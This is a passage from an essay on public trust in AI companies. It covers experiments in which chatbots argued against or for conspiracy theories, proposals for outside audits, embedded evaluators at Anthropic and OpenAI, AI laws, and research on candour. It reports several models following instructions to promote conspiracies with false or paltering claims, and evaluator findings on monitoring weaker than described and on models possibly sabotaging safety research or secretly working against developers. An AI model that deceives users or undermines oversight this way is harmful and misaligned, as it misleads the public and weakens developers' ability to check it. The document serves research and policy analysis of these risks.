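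A better scale would include questions about specific secret agreements, such as whether the leading companies have privately agreed to hide dangerous test results. Researchers still couldn't tell Ana from Ben without also asking people what evidence would change their minds, and then showing them that evidence.

### Changing minds with facts

Some recent experiments have come close to testing this view, though mostly on topics other than AI. Costello, Pennycook and Rand explain in *Just the Facts* (November 2026) that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories usually had modest effects, which often shrank or vanished among committed believers. Many researchers concluded that evidence alone could not change such beliefs because people held them for other reasons, such as loyalty to a group. In 2024, however, the same three researchers reported that a conversation with an AI chatbot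 substantially reduced conspiracy beliefs. *Just the Facts* investigates why.

In two experiments, 2,193 American adults each described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. An AI model restated the theory, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The participant then discussed the theory with a chatbot instructed to argue against it, and rated their confidence again.

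In the standard version of the first experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6. The researchers then changed one ingredient at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants knew that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Chatbot had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
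| Chatbot gave much shorter replies | 13.8 |
| Chatbot had instructions to avoid facts and reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse. In those conversations the chatbot still said the theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think about the victims of the September 11 attacks. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so the other changes may have had smaller effects.

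The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and added a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the standard conversation and by 1.4 in the control group. A single written message that addressed the participant's own reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, so most of the effect did not depend on a long conversation. In the 2024 research, the effect was still there two months later.

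The conversations also worked on people who did not trust AI. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 participants and found a larger effect among people with more trust in AI, but belief among those with low trust still fell by 10.7 points more than in the control group. They also cite an experiment by Boissin and others in which the effect was about as large when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. People seem able to judge an argument separately from its source, which is encouraging for anyone who has to correct a false belief without being trusted.

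The average participant still thought the theory was more likely true than false after the conversation. In the second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. For one person, that change would match evidence about twice as likely if the theory is false as if it is true, which is useful but far from conclusive. About 23% of those who had started on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side.

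In the first experiment, the researchers analysed written explanations from 1,058 participants who had taken part in versions with facts, and 474 of them had not lowered their rating. Some complained that the chatbot was biased, but others said that its arguments lacked depth or evidence. It isn't unreasonable to be not persuaded by a poor argument, so these 474 people are not all like Ben. The experiments show that many believers respond to evidence, and that self-sealing beliefs are less common than many researchers had assumed, but they can't show how many people would reject all evidence. The participants had also volunteered for online studies, which may not attract the most committed believers.

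Dow thinks people should act now, before conspiracy beliefs about AI become entrenched. Psychologists call such advance correction prebunking. For example, a teacher might explain how a misleading claim works before students come across it. The results in *Just the Facts* make acting early seem less urgent, because in the first experiment the standard conversation worked even on the fifth of participants with the strongest beliefs.

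Prebunking by AI companies could also lead people to dismiss true accusations. If OpenAI had spent the spring of 2024 warning the public about conspiracy theories, fewer people might have believed the true story about its exit agreements when it came out that May. Teaching people how to check accusations would be safer than telling them which ones to reject.

### Chatbots can also spread conspiracy theories

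If a chatbot can use facts to talk people out of conspiracy theories, it might also use invented facts to talk people into them. The same three researchers and several others tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in January 2026. In the study, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot that was allowed to lie then argued either for or against it.

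A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The ordinary version lowered belief by 12.9 points and raised it by 11.9, so the safeguards made little difference.

Participants couldn't easily tell when the chatbot was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated it as about equally unbiased whichever side it took. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading ones.

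Some of the results favoured the truth. When the chatbot argued against a theory, 16% of participants shifted their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. Conversations against a theory also made people much less willing to post in support of it on social media, while conversations in favour had little effect on what people would post. After the researchers revealed the deception and a chatbot rebutted the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started.

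In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but raised it by only 4.6 points when told to promote a theory. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it did not try to, and it often argued against the theory once it started setting out the facts.

The remaining rise of 4.6 points is a reason for caution because it shows that a chatbot can mislead people with mostly true statements, which the researchers call paltering. For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that an AI model had failed every test of its ability to carry out a cyberattack, but not mention that the tests were easy, and a fact-checker who checked each sentence would find no errors.

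The last experiment compared four leading models from early 2026, all with their normal safeguards. The table shows what happened when the researchers told them to promote a conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
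| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so developers can evidently build a capable model that resists being used this way. Claude raised belief at least as much as Grok and Gemini did, though the share of its claims that were false was about half of theirs. This again suggests that a chatbot can be persuasive without making false claims often. All four developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

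These results weaken the case for using chatbots to correct false beliefs about AI companies. Debunking experiments show that a chatbot can persuade people with facts, but users can't easily tell facts from made-up claims during a conversation. A company could probably make its chatbot give a flattering account of the company's safety record, and many users would find it convincing.

### Theories about the chatbot's own maker

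The theories in these experiments were mostly about subjects other than AI, such as the moon landing, the September 11 attacks, the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and aliens. Theories about AI companies differ in ways that should make them harder to correct.

One difference is that the chatbot may be made by the company being accused. OpenAI benefits if people believe that its safety tests are honest, but it has no particular stake in whether they believe in the moon landing. If a user asks ChatGPT whether OpenAI stages its tests, a bare denial should do little to change their mind. ChatGPT could more usefully point them to evidence they can check elsewhere, such as a report by the UK's AI Security Institute.

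The finding that debunking works on people with little trust in AI doesn't settle this. Those participants distrusted AI in general, but probably few of them thought the chatbot had a stake in whether the moon landing was real. Ben might find a competitor's chatbot more convincing, because its maker would gain if OpenAI looked bad. But it wouldn't help if he believes that all the companies are in league.

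A chatbot also has more evidence to use against some conspiracy theories than others. Evidence for the moon landing includes rock samples that scientists in many countries have studied. Some theories about AI companies can also be answered with public evidence, such as the 2013 record of Dario Amodei discussing the danger. But if someone suspects that a company withheld a bad test result, a chatbot has no evidence to offer unless the company has let someone check. The experiments found that chatbots persuaded people mainly with facts, so correction will probably work worst on suspicions about what happens inside the companies, where outsiders have the fewest facts.

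An accusation against an AI company may also be true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had an AI system fact-check the theories that their participants named, and it rated 91% as false and 2% as true, so reducing belief in them nearly always made participants more accurate. But some accusations against AI companies have been true, including the one about OpenAI's exit agreements. A chatbot that talked people out of that suspicion in early 2024 would have made them less accurate, yet this would have counted as a success in an experiment that measured only how far belief fell.

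Correcting every conspiracy belief about AI would probably still leave much of the public's distrust in place. Most Americans in the CBS poll from May thought that AI companies wanted more power for themselves. That opinion does not depend on a secret plot, so debunking conspiracy theories would not refute it.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could run a similar experiment to find out whether evidence corrects conspiracy beliefs about AI companies. They would need some accusations that are known to be true, such as the one about OpenAI's exit agreements, and some that are known to be false, such as the claim that Amodei invented his fears to sell Claude.

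Each participant would rate several accusations and then read one message about each, presenting the relevant evidence. A message is enough, because *Just the Facts* estimated that a single one had 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. It also lets researchers show everyone the same words. They could tell different groups that the message came from the accused company's chatbot, a competitor's chatbot, or a university with no ties to either company. Some versions would cite evidence that outsiders can check, and others only the company's own statements. The researchers would have to tell participants the truth about the source afterwards.

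They would also need many participants. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, groups of about 350 people were large enough to detect a difference of about 4.6 points. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 1,400 people per group.

If corrective messages led people to believe false accusations less and true ones more, whoever they thought had written the messages, then the view that evidence can correct these beliefs would hold for AI companies too. If the same messages worked much less well under the accused company's name, companies should leave the correcting to someone else. If people came to doubt true and false accusations alike, the messages would only be reassuring them, and a company that used them would make its customers easier to deceive.

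## The view that outside checks should replace the company's word

Outsiders know little about what happens inside AI companies, so people who try to correct false beliefs about the companies often have little evidence to offer. Some researchers and policymakers want to fix this lack of information first. They think someone outside the company should read its test logs and report what they contain, so that the company doesn't have to persuade the public that its tests are honest.

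*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed version of this proposal. Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI. Several of the 48 contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably do some of the auditing.

Supporters of outside checks don't think companies can solve the problem by publishing more. A full description of a model's safeguards could help people get round them, and most readers couldn't interpret raw test logs. Investors can't go through a bank's ledgers either, so an auditor does it and they read the auditor's opinion. AI auditors would likewise see confidential material, check the developer's safety and security claims against it, and publish conclusions that outsiders can use.

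### What an auditor would examine

The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; behaviour the developer didn't intend; theft of models or user data; and social harms, such as addiction to chatbots. For each, the auditor would check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices are good enough, judged by its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The second check matters because a company can truthfully report that it follows a weak policy.

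Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models, because an auditor who saw only the public version of a model would miss dangers in how the developer's own staff use it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point about the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose long before outsiders had a finished model to test. An auditor would therefore need to interview staff and examine the company's training processes, its allocation of computing power, and its records of how it made decisions.

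Audits would vary in depth, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much an auditor accepted without checking.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on what the company tells them, and mainly assess a particular system | Best existing practice; proposed minimum for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
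| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted, across all relevant systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any important deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Ben thinks companies stage whatever the auditors see. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule that out, and nobody knows how to do one yet. An auditor at a lower level could honestly say that staging seemed unlikely, or that it would have taken a lot of people, but not that it was impossible.

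### What a clean report would mean

A financial audit covers a year that has already ended, but an AI system may change the week after it is audited. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the conditions each finding depends on, and they want the finding to lapse when any of those conditions stops being true. Suppose an auditor found in March that a company monitored all its AI agents. If the company gave some of them a new tool in April that the monitors couldn't detect, the March finding should no longer count.

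A clean report can also be accurate but tell readers little about safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and training may just have taught models to do well on existing tests. An auditor could confirm that a model scored 98% on such a test without knowing what the score meant.

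METR's recent work for Anthropic illustrates the problem. Anthropic had concluded that, as of 15 July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the conclusion but not with much of the reasoning. According to a Japanese account of the review by 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because the safeguards worked. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk.

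A headline that METR agreed with Anthropic would be true, but readers could easily take it as an endorsement of the safeguards. If the models' limited ability kept the risk low, the finding might not hold for the next model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly mixed conclusion about the danger of AI speeding up its own development. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

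The reviewers of the misalignment section also saw a private version of the risk report, with examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. These examples led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and that the risk of models sabotaging safety research was higher. This is good evidence for the central claim of the auditing proposal, because access led the reviewers to a less flattering conclusion than they would have reached without it.

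### Anthropic's terms for METR

In his September essay, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access inside Anthropic. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started.

The team's six members have company computers and desks. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors and watch how models are trained and how safeguards perform. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. It withholds customers' data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture (their internal design). 春夏冬 reports Anthropic's reasoning that a leak of the design would be damaging,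 because METR also works with rival developers, and that the design seldom matters to a risk assessment. Anthropic can approve an exception when it does matter. The six may not share what they learn with the rest of METR.

METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards, and Anthropic can't veto it. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories fixed beforehand, such as trade secrets. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. METR can say publicly what access it actually got and whether it thought a redaction was justified.

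Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. At the lowest of its three tiers, Anthropic chooses what an evaluator sees and has to approve anything the evaluator publishes. A reader who hears that an outside body has examined Claude therefore needs to know that body's tier.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how redaction can work in practice. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR describes Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information in the post, which sounds broader than the fixed categories in the October announcement. METR was still able to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

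Jurkovic and colleagues had worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto their whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. So the formal rights don't predict how much readers will see. The subject probably matters more, since evidence about how fast a company is improving its models is very valuable to its competitors.

After the November assessment, Ana knows that evidence is missing, roughly what kind it is, and that METR has seen it. That is much better than before, when she could only guess whether the company had withheld something. But she still can't check METR's reasoning. For the redacted part, she has to trust METR instead of the company, which helps only if METR has less reason to mislead her.

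The arrangement also depends on Anthropic's goodwill, since the company describes it as voluntary. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected in September that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

### OpenAI's four assessors

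Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations, each with a separate task. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the task descriptions at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
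| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | The computations inside models during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI, mainly to help its own staff |

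OpenAI has loosened its terms since the previous year. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything and to keep the contract's terms confidential. The new assessors publish their own conclusions. OpenAI can still ask them to delay publication and to remove confidential information, including evidence for their findings, but Apollo's terms rule out removing something just because it makes OpenAI look bad.

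If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo's team something important in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This unusual rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over what its staff can reveal. The usefulness of reporting a refusal depends on how specific Apollo can be. Ana would know where to look if Apollo wrote "OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about its monitoring", but she would learn almost nothing from "OpenAI declined to confirm some statements".

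Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish any results about it, even though the public knows least about such models.

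Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and Transluce can also take disputes there. The committee is above OpenAI's managers but not outside OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist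 for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme and also recognise that it falls short of what Altman promised. That seems right. The assessors are studying serious questions with material that outsiders couldn't see before. But publicly promising one thing and offering something narrower two months later is also the kind of conduct that has lost AI companies trust. The pilots will end within months unless OpenAI agrees to extend them. OpenAI intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027, but the two organisations haven't settled the details.

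The most useful clause in these agreements may be the one that lets assessors describe the agreements' limits. If an assessor can say publicly that a company refused to show it something, Ana can use the refusal as evidence. Under the 2025 contracts, she might never have learned about the request.

### What a law can do that a contract can't

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not Elon Musk's xAI, and METR could not make xAI take part. A contract also can't subject a company to fines for lying to the public, or protect an employee who goes to the authorities. Several governments have passed laws that do some of this.

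| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, as amended | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

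SB 53 prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. This can make a safety claim more credible even to someone who distrusts the company. In the earlier invented example, a company's announcement that its model was safe raised a reader's belief only from 70% to 72%, because the reader thought the company would say the same about 90% of unsafe models. If fear of prosecution cut that 90% to 50%, the same announcement would raise the reader's belief to 82%.

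A million dollars probably isn't enough to have that effect. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns that much in under half an hour. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. A lawsuit could still hurt a company by forcing it to hand over internal documents, as happened to the tobacco companies.

SB 53 also makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, and punishes those that secretly break it. They can still weaken the framework, as Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but they have to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

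Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an outside audit. The European code comes closer by asking developers to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but the AI Act behind it is binding and gives the European Commission powers that METR lacks at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commission can demand documents, inspect a model or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company that gives misleading answers.

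Whistleblower protection gives the public another source of information. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves managing catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, the federal government, or a manager or colleague who can deal with it. Contracts can't lawfully forbid these reports, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could no longer keep them from the authorities. Large developers must also provide a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. But the law doesn't protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and an employee in his position probably couldn't rely on this law. Extending protection to reports made to accredited evaluators would be a small change that would make embedded evaluation work better.

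The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and some members of Congress want a federal law that would override them.

Britain instead has a publicly funded AI Security Institute, whose technical staff test leading models before and after release if the companies agree to give them access. The institute can embarrass a developer by publishing a bad result, as a private evaluator can, but it can't order the developer to delay a release. Its main advantages are that it doesn't need the companies' money and can handle classified information.

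Brundage and colleagues want governments to supervise the auditors too. They propose a body modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Anthropic also wants governments involved, and aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how they could support embedded evaluators.

### If people distrust the government too

None of this will reassure someone who thinks the government is colluding with the companies. Many people polled in both the United States and Britain also doubted the government.

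But legal duties can be useful to people who distrust officials, because they work partly by giving evidence and rights to people outside government. If a company must publish its safety framework, a journalist or a rival can compare it with what the company does. An employee who reports a danger can sue if the company retaliates, whatever the attorney general thinks of AI.

California's attorney general, the European Commission and the Trump administration also have different voters and often dislike each other, so agreement between them should count for more than several reports from a single government.

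Governments can have political motives other than protecting a company. Trump called fears of AI a hoax, and his administration restricted Anthropic's exports. A federal finding for or against Anthropic might therefore reflect the White House's opinion of the company. Regulators could reduce suspicion of political bias by publishing their criteria before inspections and applying them equally to every developer.

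### Being reassured is not the same as having a say

Even if the audits worked perfectly and the public believed a report that a new model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, people could still object that nobody had asked them whether to take that chance. Better evidence can't resolve this objection, which is about legitimacy rather than credibility.

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler used interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts, and second interviews with 804 of them a year later. Their view of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on whether they thought the procedures were fair than on whether they got the result they wanted. People thought a procedure was fairer if they could state their case and if the officials seemed neutral and honest and treated them with respect.

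An auditor can provide some neutrality, but an audit gives the public no chance to state its case. Tyler's findings suggest that this could matter even to people who would have approved of the decision. However, his participants were judging public authorities, many of which they had dealt with in person. Most people never deal with an AI company's staff, and many would deny that a company has any right to make such decisions, even if it consulted them politely.

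Anthropic has tried giving the public a say in one of its decisions. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask roughly 1,000 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise. Participants could propose rules and vote on other people's through Polis, an online platform. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, turned the remaining statements that had broad support into a "constitution", and trained a model to follow it.

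About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility for disabled people. The resulting model showed less social bias than a comparison model and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Ordinary people can evidently produce rules that a developer can use without making its model worse.

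The exercise gave participants little power, though. They voted on statements but didn't meet to discuss them or question experts, as members of a citizens' assembly would. Anthropic chose the question, asking how a chatbot should behave rather than whether to build a more powerful one. It also decided what to do with the answers, and later added a disability rights principle from the exercise to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The researchers didn't test whether participants or anyone else trusted Anthropic more afterwards.

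Consultation can make people feel that a decision is fair even if they had no influence over it. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) ran an experiment in which students received a work target. Some could comment before the experimenter set it, some could comment only afterwards, too late to change it, and some couldn't comment at all. Students who commented in time thought the procedure was the fairest, followed by those who commented too late, then those who couldn't comment. A company could therefore gain some goodwill from a consultation it planned to ignore, and people like Ana would be right to ask what the last consultation had changed.

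A regulator could give the public more influence by letting a panel of randomly chosen people decide what the auditors check. After hearing from developers and their critics, the panel would say how much risk it would accept from a new model, and for what benefits. Auditors would report whether the model met that standard, which would leave them the technical work but not the choice of how much risk is acceptable. The regulator would have to explain publicly any decision to depart from the standard.

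## Whether admitting bad news raises or lowers trust

Auditors and embedded evaluators will find failures, and AI companies will have to decide how openly to discuss them. Some researchers think admitting a failure builds trust because it shows that a company doesn't hide things. Others think it frightens people and gives conspiracy theorists real events to build on. Both could be right, since a report that an AI model broke into a website can make the developer seem more honest and the model seem more dangerous.

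Some experiments support the worry about fear. The Communication Initiative, a network that summarises research on communication, describes studies about vaccination against a fictional disease. Participants exposed to more fear became more hesitant about the vaccine, and the more hesitant they were, the more they believed anti-vaccine conspiracy theories. The researchers suggest that people use such theories to justify a gut reaction. Someone alarmed by an AI incident might likewise come to believe in a plot to justify their alarm.

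### Bad news about vaccines

The closest experiments on candour come from the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues compared vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine with specific messages about either its good features or its bad ones. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports that more than 13,000 people took part, half of them Danes and half Americans. The researchers preregistered the experiments, committing to their methods in advance.

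The openly negative messages reduced people's willingness to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and strengthened belief in conspiracy theories. An authority that kept quiet about the vaccine's weaknesses to protect uptake would therefore have lost trust without increasing uptake.

AI companies may not get the same result. Health authorities were describing vaccines made by other organisations, whereas an AI company describes its own product. And the participants read about one vaccine, while AI companies have lately had new failures to report almost every month.

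Openness doesn't always reduce acceptance. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* found that detailed information, including clinical trial results, had no significant effect on British participants' intention to get vaccinated. Those vaccines had done well in their trials, so the information contained little bad news. Bad news, rather than openness itself, seems to reduce acceptance.

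Some people also say that a lack of openness made them more sceptical. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 Germans who were hesitant about the Covid-19 vaccine. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand, and 61% felt that key information was missing. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because people often misjudge why they hold an opinion, and missing information is an easy reason to give.

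Sounding doubtful about something well established can do harm, and it isn't candour. In an experiment described by the University of Erfurt, a revised message about vaccines from the CDC, the US public health agency, lowered participants' trust in the CDC and increased conspiratorial thinking and unrealistic demands for proof. Cornelia Betsch, a professor at the university, says communication has to match the evidence. An AI company that exaggerated its doubts to look humble might do similar damage.

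### Ranges cost less than vague caveats

Companies often have no failure to admit but don't know how large a risk is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 people on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more trust.

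| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to trust in the number or in the writers, but the caveat lowered both. In a second experiment, the caveat again lowered trust in the number, though not in the writers. People's prior beliefs about a topic affected how much they trusted the facts but not how they reacted to the uncertainty, which is encouraging for a subject as divisive as AI. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment with 10,519 people, which found that a range around Covid-19 statistics might slightly lower trust in the number but didn't affect trust in its source.

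However, averages can hide disagreement, because the same admission can strengthen some readers' trust and confirm other readers' suspicion. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes research in which officials gave a range for an environmental health risk. Between 25% and 49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, and between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

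Anthropic's reports on catastrophic risk use words where van der Bles and colleagues would suggest numbers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". The original report had not considered the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The correction was candid, but readers can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

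A numerical range isn't always the better way to express uncertainty. Unemployment statistics come from large surveys with a known margin of error, but the chance that an AI model causes a catastrophe is mostly a matter of judgement, so a narrow range would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. People also may not notice how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of a range, trust hardly changed. A company could therefore publish a range that was far too narrow, and few readers would object.

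### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked college students to rate 45 invented news events about a nuclear power plant by how strongly each would affect their trust in its managers. Bad events affected their trust far more than good ones. The only good event with a large effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down.

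Slovic gave several reasons for the asymmetry. Bad news usually takes the form of a definite event, such as an accident, whereas safe operation is a long run of uneventful days. People also find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. This should make a company's report of its own failure more credible, but it also means people will probably accept that the failure happened.

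The events in Slovic's list were not equally important, which may have exaggerated the difference. For example, a plant falsifying its records is a much more extreme event than an ordinary inspection. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) looked for another explanation in a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food. Bad events again had more influence overall, but people who already had firm opinions mostly interpreted events to fit those opinions. Among people without a firm opinion, bad events still had more influence.

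Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, so the companies face an audience that has largely made up its mind. Poortinga and Pidgeon's evidence suggests that many of these people will treat an admission of bad news as confirmation of what they already thought. But they also have less trust to lose, so an admission may do less harm to a distrusted company than to a popular one.

### Apologies, denials and silence

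Trust also depends on how a company responds to accusations. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004) showed people a video of a job interview with an accountant whose previous employer had accused them of filing an incorrect tax return. The accusation was either that the accountant didn't know the tax rules well enough (a failure of competence) or that they had broken the rules on purpose (a failure of integrity). The accountant either apologised or denied the accusation.

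An apology restored more trust than a denial after a failure of competence, but less after a failure of integrity. The researchers suggest this is because people think anyone can make a mistake and learn from it, but that a single dishonest act reveals a dishonest person. Someone who apologises for cheating therefore confirms to others that they are dishonest.

Denial was risky because it earned the accountant more trust than an apology if later evidence pointed to innocence, but less if it pointed to guilt. Companies take the same risk when they deny an accusation. Sam Altman denied having known about the threat in OpenAI's exit agreements, but his denial looked much weaker once Vox published documents with his signature.

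The same researchers studied silence in *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim, Cooper and Dirks, 2007). After a failure of competence, refusing to confirm or deny an accusation worked about as badly as denying it, and after a failure of integrity it worked about as badly as apologizing. So "no comment" gives a company little protection, even when its lawyers have a good reason for it.

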